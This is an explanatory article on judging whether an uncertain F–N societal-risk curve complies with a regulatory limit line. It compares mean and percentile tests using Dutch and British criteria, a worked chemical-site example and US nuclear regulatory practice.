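# Judging compliance when an uncertain F–N curve crosses a societal-risk limit line

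## F–N curves, limit lines and families of curves

Societal risk is the risk that one accident kills many people, as distinct from the yearly chance that a particular person dies. Regulators of chemical plants, dams and other hazardous works often judge it with a graph called an F–N curve, which shows how often per year an activity is likely to kill N or more people, for every N from a handful to thousands. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph. The criterion is that the activity's curve must stay below this line at every N.

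It is easy to compare a single F–N curve with the limit line, but rare accidents seldom allow a single curve. A chemical site may have run for forty years without killing anybody, so an analyst estimating whether a disaster there happens once in 100,000 years or once in a million has to rely mainly on failure records from other plants, models of gas clouds and judgement. Different plausible inputs give different curves. If some of a site's curves lie entirely below the line and others rise above it for part of their length, the official who grants or refuses the permit still has to decide whether the site complies.

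### From a list of accidents to a curve

An F–N curve is built from a list of accident scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the complete list, which records what happens in each scenario, how likely it is and how much damage it does. To turn the list into a curve, the analyst sorts the scenarios from least to most severe and adds up their likelihoods, starting with the most severe. The running total at each scenario is the likelihood of that much damage or more.

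*Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online textbook from Delft University of Technology, gives an example with only two accidents. One kills 10 people and has a probability of 0.01 per year. The other kills 100 and has a probability of 0.001 per year.

| Deaths N | Yearly probability of this accident | Yearly probability of N or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

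The entry 0.011 is the sum of both probabilities, because an accident that kills 100 people also kills at least 10. The graph is a staircase that stays at 0.011 up to 10 deaths, then drops to 0.001 and stays there up to 100 deaths, where it ends. Kaplan and Garrick regarded such a staircase as an approximation to a smooth curve, since an entry like "pipe break" stands for a range of breaks with slightly different damage. Analysts usually plot both axes on logarithmic scales, so that accidents with 10 deaths and 1,000 deaths fit on the same page.

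Statisticians call this kind of graph a complementary cumulative distribution function (CCDF), which gives the probability of exceeding each level of harm. An F–N curve differs slightly at the steps because regulators count N deaths *or more*. At 10 deaths the curve is at 0.011, while the probability of more than 10 deaths is 0.001. Most F–N curves also plot frequencies (events per year) instead of yearly probabilities, but the two are practically equal for accidents this rare.

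The area under the curve is the expected number of deaths per year. In the Delft example it is 0.2, with half from each accident. Kaplan and Garrick objected to treating this number as the risk itself, because it equates a frequent small accident with a rare large one. They wanted decision-makers to see the whole curve.

### The limit line and the intolerability ratio

A limit line gives the highest tolerated frequency at each number of deaths. The usual form is

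F = C/N^α

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, another chapter of the textbook, explains that C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. C is the frequency that the formula allows for one death or more. On logarithmic axes the formula becomes log F = log C − α log N, a straight line with slope −α. Some regulators also cut the line off, for instance by starting it at a minimum number of deaths.

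If α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, so frequency multiplied by deaths is constant along the line. If α is 2, such an accident must be a hundred times rarer. The Delft authors call the first line risk neutral and the second risk averse. They attribute the second to public aversion to disasters, because people may mind a thousand deaths in one explosion more than a thousand deaths in separate road accidents.

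That extra weight is larger than it looks on the graph. In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineer Niels Peter Høj expressed it in money. If society would pay 7 million Swiss francs to prevent the death in a single-death accident, a line with α = 2 implies that it would pay 700 million francs to prevent each death in an accident that kills 100. Høj advised regulators to consider carefully whether they intend this, and preferred to estimate the indirect costs of large accidents openly rather than include them in the slope.

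One number can express how a curve stands to its line. At every N, divide the curve's frequency by the limit, and keep the largest result. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, introduced this measure, here called the intolerability ratio. For a straight line, Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, write it as

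v = max over N of F(N) × N^α / C

A curve complies if v is at most 1. If v is 3, the operator would have to cut the frequency at the worst point to a third of its value to comply. For a staircase curve, only the right-hand end of each step needs checking, because the curve stays level along a step while the limit falls.

Evans and Verlander devised the ratio to attack limit lines. It depends only on the worst point of the curve. Høj gave an example with the line F = 0.01/N. An activity with one possible accident, whose curve just touches the line, causes 0.01 expected deaths per year. An activity whose curve touches the line at every whole number up to 1,000 has the same ratio of 1 but causes about 0.075 expected deaths per year, 7.5 times as many.

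The second objection concerns consistency. Evans and Høj take one system that kills 10 people 0.1 times a year and another that kills 100 people 0.01 times a year. Against the line F = 1/N, each has a ratio of exactly 1. Treating the two as one system and adding their limits makes the line 2/N. The combined frequency of 10 or more deaths is 0.11 and the limit there is 0.2, so the ratio falls to 0.55. The combined system therefore has a comfortable margin, although neither system had any margin separately and nothing about the plants has changed. Evans and Verlander concluded that regulators should stop using limit lines and instead minimise the expected harm from accidents, suitably weighted.

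Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), took a milder view. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it conceded that F–N curves have drawbacks but found them helpful, if used sensibly, "in the absence of much else". The objections concern whether a limit line is a good criterion, but they also matter to an official who has to apply one to an uncertain curve, because any test built on the ratio also ignores the rest of the curve.

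### The Dutch line and the British point

The Dutch line comes from a 2004 decree on hazardous sites, the *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen*. The decree gives three values: at most 10⁻⁵ per year for accidents that kill 10 or more people, 10⁻⁷ for 100 or more and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 or more. All three lie on the line F = 10⁻³/N², which is how the Delft authors state it. The line starts at 10 deaths.

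HSE proposed to regard the risk from a major industrial activity as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 people or more have an estimated frequency above 1 in 5,000 per year. It based this figure on the risk that ministers had tolerated around Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. This single point does not set limits for other numbers of deaths, such as 20 or 500. HSE extended it to a line in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide for inspectors that has since been withdrawn. The guide covers sites under Britain's major-hazard regulations (COMAH) and their operators' duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE assumed that the line has a slope of −1. Since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01, the line is F = 10⁻²/N.

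| Deaths N | Dutch line, 10⁻³/N² per year | British line, 10⁻²/N per year | British limit divided by Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 100 |
| 50 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |

At 100 deaths, the Dutch limit is once in ten million years and the British limit is once in ten thousand. The gap widens as the number of deaths increases because the Dutch line is steeper. Part of the gap at 100 deaths depends on the slope HSE assumed, because the British figure there is an extension of the line from 50 deaths. At 50 deaths, where no extension is needed, the two limits still differ by a factor of 500.

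The Dutch and British criteria also differ in legal force. The Dutch values are orientation values. A licensing authority must compare a site's societal risk with them and justify its decision, but it may accept a site above the line if it gives reasons. The binding limit in the Staatsblad decree is for individual risk, set at 10⁻⁶ per year at homes, schools and similar buildings. Under the newer Environment Act, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet for the Dutch fire services, authorities no longer have to use a calculated curve, though they must still take account of the chance that ten or more people die. The British point marks the boundary of intolerable risk, but HSE described its criteria as guidelines for commonsense use, not rigid benchmarks. Ben Ale, who compared the two systems in *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005), warned that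 criteria may differ in meaning even where the numbers are the same. The thousandfold gap between the two formulas is therefore a poor measure of how much safer one country's sites are.

### How one curve becomes a family

The comparison involves two kinds of uncertainty. An analyst who knew that a tank fails once in 100,000 years still could not say whether it will fail next year. Risk analysts call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty, and each F–N curve already expresses it. The analyst may also not know whether the true frequency is once in 100,000 years or once in a million. This is epistemic uncertainty, which better evidence can reduce.

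Kaplan and Garrick used a coin to explain the difference between frequency and probability. The probability of heads on the next toss is a single number, but the answer to what share of 10,000 tosses will come up heads is a range of possible shares, some more probable than others. They reserved "frequency" for the share that the tosses would show and "probability" for the degree of confidence in each possible share. The range gives more information than the single number, which might be one half for both a coin from the mint and a bent coin that nobody has tossed, even though the range for the bent coin is far wider.

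For a hazardous site, the equivalent of the 10,000 tosses is a thought experiment in which the site is run a great many times and each type of accident is counted. The counts would give a single F–N curve with no uncertainty. Nobody has done this experiment, so the analyst can only assign probabilities to the curves it might produce, and those curves with their probabilities make up the curve family.

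Accident records narrow the family of curves only modestly. If 1,000 similar sites each run for 50 years and the true frequency of a given type of accident is 10⁻⁶ per site per year, the chance of seeing no such accident is about 95 per cent. If the frequency is 10⁻⁵, the chance is still about 61 per cent. Fifty thousand site-years without an accident therefore favour the lower frequency by only about three to two.

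An analyst can build the family by giving every uncertain input a probability distribution, drawing one value from each, calculating the resulting F–N curve and repeating this several thousand times. Kaplan and Garrick calculated the family directly. They added up the list from the bottom, as in the Delft table, but added probability distributions instead of single numbers, and they gave a separate formula for frequencies that depend on one another. If the numbers of deaths are also uncertain, the curve's steps move sideways as well as up and down.

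Kaplan and Garrick drew the family as a set of percentile curves. At each number of deaths N, the analyst is 90 per cent confident that accidents with at least N deaths are no more frequent than the value on the curve marked 0.90. A curve that joins such values across N is a pointwise percentile curve. It need not coincide with any single member of the family, since a member that ranks high at 10 deaths may rank low at 100.

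Kaplan and Garrick offered the family of curves as a reply because, in their experience, somebody always asks how confident the analyst is in a risk curve. That question had been the main criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational analysts with the same evidence must arrive at the same family, but having the same evidence is a demanding condition. Two consultancies that rely on different failure records, or disagree about which records apply to the plant, will draw different families for the same site.

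Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a row to the list for accidents that nobody has thought of, and estimating its frequency from the fact that no such accident has yet happened anywhere. If an analyst leaves this row out, the family of curves reflects uncertainty about the listed accidents but not about whether the list is complete.

### A site with two scenarios

An invented chemical site has two possible accidents. In scenario A, a limited release of toxic gas kills 10 people. In scenario B, a whole tank fails and kills 100. The analyst's median estimate of the frequency of A is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, so the true frequency is as likely to be above this value as below it. The median for B is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per year. The example treats the numbers of deaths as certain to keep the arithmetic short.

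Both frequencies have a lognormal distribution, so that the logarithm of the frequency follows the familiar bell curve. Errors are then multiplicative: the estimate is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. The error factor, defined as the 95th percentile divided by the median, is 10 for both scenarios. The analyst therefore believes with 90 per cent confidence that the frequency of A lies between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, a hundredfold range. (In the formula for the lognormal distribution, an error factor of 10 corresponds to a standard deviation of ln 10/1.645, or about 1.40, for the natural logarithm.)

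Both scenarios count as accidents with 10 or more deaths, but B is so much rarer than A that it raises the first row of the following table by at most about 3 per cent, too little to show after rounding.

| Deaths N | Median F(N) per year | 95th percentile of F(N) per year | Dutch limit per year | Median divided by limit | 95th percentile divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 | 3 |
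| 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 | 3 |

The curve here clearly complies with the extended British line, since even the 95th percentile reaches only 3 per cent of the limit at 10 deaths and 0.3 per cent at 100. Against the Dutch line, the intolerability ratio is 0.3 for the curve through the medians and 3 for the curve through the 95th percentiles.

Members of the family can also exceed the line at one step and stay below it at the other. For example, if A has a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and B has a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁷, both well inside the analyst's range, the curve is at 22 per cent of the limit at 10 deaths but twice the limit at 100. How common such mixed curves are depends on whether the two frequencies share their errors, which the table does not show. If one uncertain input, such as a leak rate for valves, drives both frequencies, the whole curve shifts up or down together. Mixed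 curves are more common if the errors are unrelated.

The operator of this site can present the median curve and point to a margin of a factor of more than three. A neighbour can reply that, on the analyst's figures, there is a one-in-twenty chance that accidents with 10 or more deaths are over three times as frequent as the Dutch value allows. Both have read the table correctly, and the wording of the criteria does little to resolve their disagreement. The Dutch decree compares its values with "the" societal risk of the site and leaves the method of calculation to ministerial rules. HSE's criterion applies when the frequency "is estimated" to exceed 1 in 5,000 per year, but it does not specify which estimate of an uncertain frequency to use. HSE's guide to inspectors described operators who plotted their accidents "with suitable error bands" and then divided the plot into broadly acceptable,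 tolerable and intolerable regions, but it gave no instruction for an error band that crosses a boundary.

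## Comparing the mean curve with the line

The simplest way for a regulator to fill this gap is to tell analysts to average the curves. At each number of deaths N, the analyst multiplies each curve's frequency by that curve's probability and adds up the results. These averages, plotted against N, form the mean curve. A site passes if its mean curve lies on or below the limit line at every N, which means the mean curve's intolerability ratio is at most 1.

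### The test on the worked site

The mean of a lognormal frequency is higher than its median. If the estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for scenario A is ten times too low, the true frequency is higher by 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the estimate is ten times too high, the true frequency is lower by only 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. The two errors are equally likely, but the first moves the average much more. The formula is

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(error factor)/1.645

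An error factor of 10 gives a standard deviation of σ = 1.40, so the mean is 2.66 times the median. The mean frequency is therefore about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per year for A and about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per year for B.

| Deaths N | Mean F(N) per year | Dutch limit per year | Mean divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.81 |
| 100 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.80 |

The site passes with a margin of about 1.2 on the mean curve, whereas the operator could claim a margin of more than three on the median curve.

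The analyst can draw this curve without knowing whether the errors in A and B are correlated, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The same property lets reactor operators add the mean risks from fires, floods and other hazards when they use *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to changing the basis of a licence.

Multiplying mean probabilities can understate the mean risk when the probabilities share the same uncertainty. Suppose a release happens only if two valves of the same type both fail, and the analyst gives that type a median failure probability of 10⁻³, with an error factor of 10. If the true value is high for one valve, it is high for the other too. Risk analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. The mean probability that both fail is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, seven times the figure from squaring the mean for one valve. The NRC asks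 operators either to carry the shared uncertainty through the whole calculation or to show that it does not matter for the decision.

The result also depends on whether the curves are averaged before or after the intolerability ratio is calculated. If the errors in A and B are unrelated, calculating each curve's ratio and then averaging the ratios gives about 1.34, and the site fails. Averaging the curves first gives a ratio of 0.81. The results differ because each curve's ratio is taken at its own worst point, which varies between curves. A rule that mentions only "the mean" would allow either calculation.

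How hard the test is to pass depends strongly on how uncertain the frequency is:

| Error factor | Mean divided by median | Largest median that passes, as a fraction of the limit | Share of the mean due to the highest 5% of possible frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 16% |
| 10 | 2.66 | 0.375 | 40% |
| 30 | 8.5 | 0.12 | 66% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 | 88% |

To pass the mean test, an operator with good data can have a median at 80 per cent of the limit, but one whose error factor is 100 needs a median at a fiftieth of it. The test therefore penalises ignorance, although the curve the official sees has no error band. It also gives operators a reason to collect better data, or to claim that their data are better than they are. The worked site passes with an error factor of 10, but with the same two medians it would fail if the factor were above about 13, and few analysts could justify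 choosing one of those figures over the other.

### The probability of an accident next year

The main argument for the mean curve is that people want to know how likely an accident with N or more deaths is next year, and the mean curve gives that probability at every N, based on everything the analyst knows today. If such accidents happen λ times a year on average, the chance of at least one next year is 1 − e^(−λ), which is practically λ when λ is small. The analyst does not know λ, but can average this chance over all the values λ might have, and the result is practically the mean of λ. For scenario A, the approximation is off by about 0.003 per cent.

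If long experience at a second site had established the frequency of the ten-death accident as 8 × 10⁻⁶, a family living beside it for a year would face the same probability of that accident as a family living beside the worked site. For a family that cares only about surviving the year, the spread in the first analyst's estimates is no reason to prefer the second site.

Unlike the mean, the median frequency does not give the probability of an accident next year. Two sites with error factors of 3 and 100 can both have a median of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, so an official comparing median curves would treat them alike. Yet the probability of an accident next year is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at the first site and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at the second, forty times as high.

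I̶t follows that an official who rejects the mean has to care about something besides next year's deaths.

 There are respectable candidates, such as what further study might reveal, or what happens when many sites share one mistake.

### Extreme curves, hidden spread and shared errors

The last column of the table above shows how much of a mean can come from a few high values. With an error factor of 100, the highest 5 per cent of possible frequencies contribute 88 per cent of the mean, and the highest 1 per cent contribute about two thirds. Nobody has measured that part of the distribution. It follows from the analyst's choice of a lognormal shape, which is usually made for convenience.

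An analyst might be 99 per cent sure that a tank failure with 100 deaths has a frequency of 10⁻⁹ per year, a hundred times below the Dutch limit, and give the remaining 1 per cent to an untested theory of metal fatigue under which the frequency is 10⁻⁵. The mean is then just over the limit of 10⁻⁷, so the site fails because of a theory that the analyst thinks is almost certainly wrong. If the 1 per cent is an honest judgement, this is the right answer to the question about next year. But if the analyst chose 1 per cent because it is a round number, and would have been as content with 0.3, the verdict depends on an arbitrary choice, because the site would pass at 0.3 per cent.

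Cautious inputs cause a different problem. *Risk and Uncertainty Analysis in Government Safety Decisions* (Paté‐Cornell, 2002) described an uncertainty analysis that starts from conservative hypotheses as essentially conditional, and examined how different levels of conservatism affect the ranking of safety measures. If an analyst assumes the worst wind direction and averages over everything else, the resulting curve is a mean only for days with that wind. The argument for using the mean no longer applies, because the curve doesn't give the probability of an accident next year.

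The mean curve also does not show the spread, so it gives no indication of how useful more information would be. A survey would add nothing at the site where the frequency is well known, but at the worked site a survey of the valves might show that the ten-death accident has a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the limit. The authority would then want to refuse the permit or demand changes. Because the two mean curves are practically the same at ten deaths, the official cannot tell from them which site to survey.

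Shared errors matter once the official is responsible for many sites. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites like the worked one and runs them for 50 years. The expected number of ten-death accidents is 0.4, whatever the spread around the mean frequency. If the frequency were known to be 8 × 10⁻⁶ everywhere, the chance of at least one accident would be 33 per cent and the chance of three or more 0.8 per cent. If all the sites use the same valve and share one unknown frequency, the chance of at least one falls to about 23 per cent, but the chance of three or more rises about fourfold, to 3.4 per cent. If the sites' errors were independent, they would largely cancel out and the first two percentages would hold.

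The same arithmetic applies to one site over 50,000 years. That timescale is irrelevant to a chemical plant but more relevant to buried waste, and the rule for the US nuclear waste repository in New Mexico tests a mean curve. The mean is accurate enough for a single plant over its working life, but an official setting national policy on a common type of plant will underestimate the chance of repeated disasters by looking only at mean curves.

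### Expected disutility instead of a line

The mean test still compares a curve with a line, so it inherits the objections that Evans and Verlander raised against lines in 1997. Those objections hold even where there is no uncertainty about the frequencies. A comparison of two invented designs for a plant, with every frequency known, illustrates the first of them:

| | Design P | Design Q |
|---|---|---|
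| Yearly frequency of an accident with 10 deaths | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Yearly frequency of an accident with 100 deaths | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Intolerability ratio against the Dutch line | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Expected deaths per year | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Frequency times deaths squared, added up | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

P passes and Q fails, although Q would cause about an eighth as many deaths on average. Aversion to disasters does not justify this result, because Q still comes out better when the deaths in each accident are squared, which makes one accident with 100 deaths count as much as a hundred accidents with 10. Q fails because its curve is slightly above the line at one point, and the test does not take into account that the curve is far below the line everywhere else.

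Evans and Verlander thought their second objection, inconsistency, was the more serious one. A limit on expected deaths would avoid it. In the earlier example, the ratio fell from 1 to 0.55 when two systems were judged as one. Each system causes one expected death a year and the pair causes two, which equals the sum of two limits of one expected death a year.

As Evans and Høj restate the argument, a limit line amounts to a minimax rule, one that judges an option by its worst feature. The alternative is to give each size of accident a disutility u(n), a number for how bad an accident with n deaths is, and to choose the option with the lowest expected total:

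expected disutility per year = Σ fᵢ × u(nᵢ)

where fᵢ is the frequency of accident i and nᵢ its deaths. A u that rises faster than n expresses aversion to disasters. Høj matched the slope of a limit line to the exponent in such a function, so the Dutch slope of 2 corresponds to u(n) = n². On that scale the two scenarios at the worked site contribute equally, about 8 × 10⁻⁴ each.

This alternative treats epistemic uncertainty in a simple way. Each frequency enters the sum once, multiplied by a fixed number. If the frequencies are uncertain, the expected value of the sum is therefore the same sum with each fᵢ replaced by its mean. The total can also be written in terms of the curve, with u(0) = 0:

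expected disutility per year = Σ over n of [u(n) − u(n−1)] × F(n)

For u(n) = n the bracket is always 1 and the sum is the area under the curve. For u(n) = n² the bracket is 2n − 1, which gives more weight to the right-hand end. Both sums are linear in F, so two families with the same mean curve get the same score, even if one is wider. An official who adopted Evans and Verlander's proposal would no longer use the line, and would need only the mean curve from the family.

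Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, regarded this as a defect. For decades, disutility functions had included a single parameter meant to control "risk aversion". Bedford showed that these functions represent aversion to disasters but neutrality towards risk, and that they are insensitive to epistemic uncertainty about frequencies. A disaster-averse person minds one accident with 100 deaths more than ten accidents with 10 deaths each, while a risk-averse person minds a one-in-ten chance that the frequency is 10⁻⁴ more than the certainty that it is 10⁻⁵. Bedford proposed a family of functions with a separate parameter for each attitude, so that the width of the curve family affects the ranking.

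Whether a regulator should have the second kind of aversion is disputed. For one site and one year, the argument from next year's probability counts against it, since the extra concern about spread would not prevent any expected deaths. The case for it is stronger for the fleet of 1,000 sites. If a third disaster does more damage to a country than the first, because hospitals or public trust are already exhausted, adding up disutility accident by accident misses part of the harm.

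Researchers at TU Delft defend limit lines, arguing that economic optimisation alone is often not sufficient for activities that put people at risk. An official who minimises expected disutility must also put a price on it, because otherwise the minimum is zero, reached by closing every site. With a limit line, the official can refuse a permit without naming a sum of money per death.

A line also loosely limits expected harm. A site whose curve stays under the Dutch line has at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths per year from accidents with 10 or more deaths, whatever its mix of scenarios. Evans and Verlander are right that sites with the same ratio can have very different expected deaths within that limit. This matters most where the line is the only test. Where the operator must also reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as in Britain, a cost comparison can account for differences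 that the line does not measure.

The slope is harder to defend. At a 2023 workshop of the JCSS, an international committee on structural safety, one discussion group agreed that F–N curves are not an appropriate way to represent risk aversion. But the group accepted that a large accident can harm society more than several small accidents with the same total number of deaths, and suggested that society might be willing to pay more to prevent it.

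### Mean values in American nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used mean values for about forty years, though mostly for quantities other than F–N curves. Hossein Nourbakhsh traces this practice in the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. In 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drafted a trial set of numerical goals. Because it expected large uncertainties and significant differences between independent estimates of the same risk, it set the limits on expected values, reasoning that a weighted average reflects some of the uncertainty.

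The panel also used a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 to give extra weight to accidents with many early deaths. If the coefficient is an exponent, an accident with 100 early deaths counts as about 250, whereas the Dutch slope implies 10,000.

The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, intended the limits in its rival proposal for comparison with mean risks, and advised that higher limits would be appropriate for more conservative estimates. Any limit line should likewise be compared with the statistic it was set for. If a regulator sets a line with typical or median estimates in mind and later compares it with means, the same line becomes a stricter standard, by a factor of 2.66 when the error factor is 10.

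The Commission adopted its final safety goals in 1986. For people living within a mile of a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. A matching objective covers cancer deaths within ten miles. The Commission chose mean estimates for testing these objectives, but added that using means does not remove the need to quantify and understand the important uncertainties. In March of that year its advisers had complained, "We fail to see appropriate guidance for including uncertainties in decision making." In 1990 the Commission told its staff that the uncertainties were still too large for the numerical objectives to serve as licensing requirements.

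Travers (1999), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a paper to the Commission from its senior staff official, wrote that the goals consider uncertainties "implicitly" because they refer to the mean of a distribution. He wanted the policy to state clearly that a safety decision must consider every type of uncertainty. He also noted that the cancer objective does not explicitly limit societal risk, since it averages the risk to individuals over the ten-mile zone. A plant with a million neighbours and one with ten thousand can have the same result, although an accident at the first would kill far more people. The American goals are thus a precedent for using the mean, but they do not limit accidents of each size as an F–N line does.

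For individual reactors, NRC uses mean values of two simpler measures: the yearly frequencies of severe core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity. An operator who wants to change the plant calculates how much the change would raise each frequency.

| Increase in mean core damage frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers the change, normally without requiring the plant's total |
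| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Would not normally consider it |

The thresholds for large early releases are ten times lower. NRC specifies means because it developed the thresholds to be compared with means, which is the reason implied by the Forum's warning. NRC regards the mean as an adequate treatment of uncertainty about parameters such as failure rates, but not of doubts about the model or about accidents that the analysis leaves out. The operator must also show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the result, and NRC expects more detail the closer the result is to a threshold. NRC deliberately drew the boundaries as blurred bands because it does not think the numbers alone are enough to decide which side a plant is on.

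An operator of the site in the worked example would have trouble with that second step. The site's mean curve passes at 0.81 with an assumed error factor of 10, but a factor of 13 is just as reasonable and would put the curve over the limit line.

In *Use of risk measures in design and licensing of future reactors*, Jamali (2010), who worked at the US Department of Energy, objected to numerical acceptance criteria more generally. Jamali accepted risk analysis as a source of insight, but argued that when a regulator labels one side of a number "acceptable", the label conveys a certainty that the calculation lacks. Taking the mean does not solve this problem, since analysts generally choose the type and width of the underlying distributions by subjective judgement. The problem is worst for new reactor designs, which have little or no operating record. Jamali feared that a regulator might reject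 a safe design over one doubtful scenario, and that engineers might stop looking for improvements once a design had passed.

Jamali mainly criticised a chart in an NRC staff report, NUREG-1860, that set a maximum frequency for each radiation dose and applied it to accident scenarios one at a time. Suppose one reactor has ten scenarios, each giving a dose of 30 rem at a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and another has a single 30-rem scenario at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Their total risk is the same, but the chart's limit at that dose is 10⁻⁵ per year, so the first reactor passes and the second fails. The rule therefore favours complicated designs whose risk is divided among many scenarios. An F–N curve avoids this fault because it adds up the frequencies of all accidents with N or more deaths, and the limit applies to that total.

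The criticism of false precision does apply here. Jamali noted that risk analysts typically treat differences smaller than about a factor of ten as meaningless, and the mean curve of the worked site lies below the Dutch line by a factor of 1.2. For designers, Jamali proposed a chart with no "acceptable" region. A diffuse band, perhaps a factor of ten wide, would separate scenarios that need additional safeguards from those that do not.

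## Comparing a chosen percentile with the line

A regulator who finds a margin of 1.2 too thin for such uncertain figures can demand more confidence by naming a high percentile, such as the 95th. The site then passes if its pointwise 95th percentile curve lies on or below the limit line at every N. In other words, the analyst must be at least 95 per cent confident, at each N taken separately, that the true frequency is within the limit. (The chance that the true curve crosses the line somewhere along its length is a different quantity, and it can exceed 5 per cent.)

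### Different percentiles, different verdicts

The median curve is the 50th percentile curve, so the operator and the neighbour in the worked example were already arguing about which percentile to use. The table compares several candidate percentiles with the Dutch line.

| Curve compared with the line | F(10) per year | F(100) per year | Intolerability ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.3 | Passes |
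| Mean | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.81 | Passes |
| 80th percentile | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.98 | Passes |
| 90th percentile | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 | Fails |
| 95th percentile | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | Fails |

The verdict changes between the 80th and the 81st percentile. Two regulators who agreed on every fact about this site's tanks and valves would still reach different verdicts if one used the 75th percentile and the other the 90th.

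The highest median that passes a 95th percentile test is, by definition, the limit divided by the error factor. With an error factor of 10, the median can be at most a tenth of the limit. The worked site's medians are three tenths of the limit, so its operator would have to cut both frequencies to a third of their current values, or produce evidence that reduces the error factor to about 3.3 without raising the medians.

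To compare a percentile with the line, the analyst also needs to know how far the scenarios share their errors, which the mean test did not require. Means add up whether or not errors are shared, but percentiles generally don't add up unless the errors are fully shared. Suppose ten scenarios have the same median and an error factor of 10. If one unknown leak rate drives them all, the 95th percentile of their total is ten times the 95th percentile of one. If their errors are unrelated, high and low errors partly cancel and the figure is roughly a third lower. The difference hardly matters on the worked site, because scenario B adds so little to the frequency of ten or more deaths, but it could decide whether a site with dozens of scenarios complies.

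### Why more ignorance can help a site pass

It seems obvious that a 95th percentile test is stricter than a mean test. For lognormal frequencies that holds only up to a point. Dividing one by the other gives

95th percentile / mean = exp(1.645σ − σ²/2)

where σ is again ln(error factor)/1.645. The first term is the distance of the 95th percentile above the median on a logarithmic scale, and the second is the distance of the mean. The second grows with the square of σ, so it eventually wins. The two are equal when σ is 3.29, which corresponds to an error factor of about 224. Beyond that, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile, and the mean test is the harder one to pass.

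The ratio peaks at exp(1.645²/2), or about 3.9, when σ is 1.645, which corresponds to an error factor of about 15. In the last column of the table, the mean stays at 8 × 10⁻⁶ per year, roughly that of scenario A, and only the analyst's uncertainty changes.

| Error factor | Highest median that passes, as a fraction of the limit | 95th percentile divided by mean | 95th percentile if the mean is 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
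|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.4 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 0.10 | 3.8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 15 | 0.067 | 3.9 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2.0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 224 | 0.0045 | 1.0 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

All six sites have practically the same probability of a ten-death accident next year. Against the Dutch limit of 10⁻⁵, the site with an error factor of 3 fails by a factor of about two, while the one with an error factor of 1,000 passes by a wide margin. To keep the mean fixed as the spread grows, the analyst has to put more of the probability on very low frequencies and balance it with a few very high ones. The high frequencies eventually lie above the 95th percentile, where they don't affect the test result.

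An error factor in the hundreds is extreme for ordinary equipment, but the mean can also exceed the 95th percentile under less unusual beliefs. When the analyst gave a 1 per cent probability to an untested theory of metal fatigue, that was enough to fail the site on the mean, but the 95th percentile was 10⁻⁹, a hundredth of the limit. It would still be 10⁻⁹ if the theory implied a disaster every ten years, because a 1 per cent probability is too small to affect the 95th percentile.

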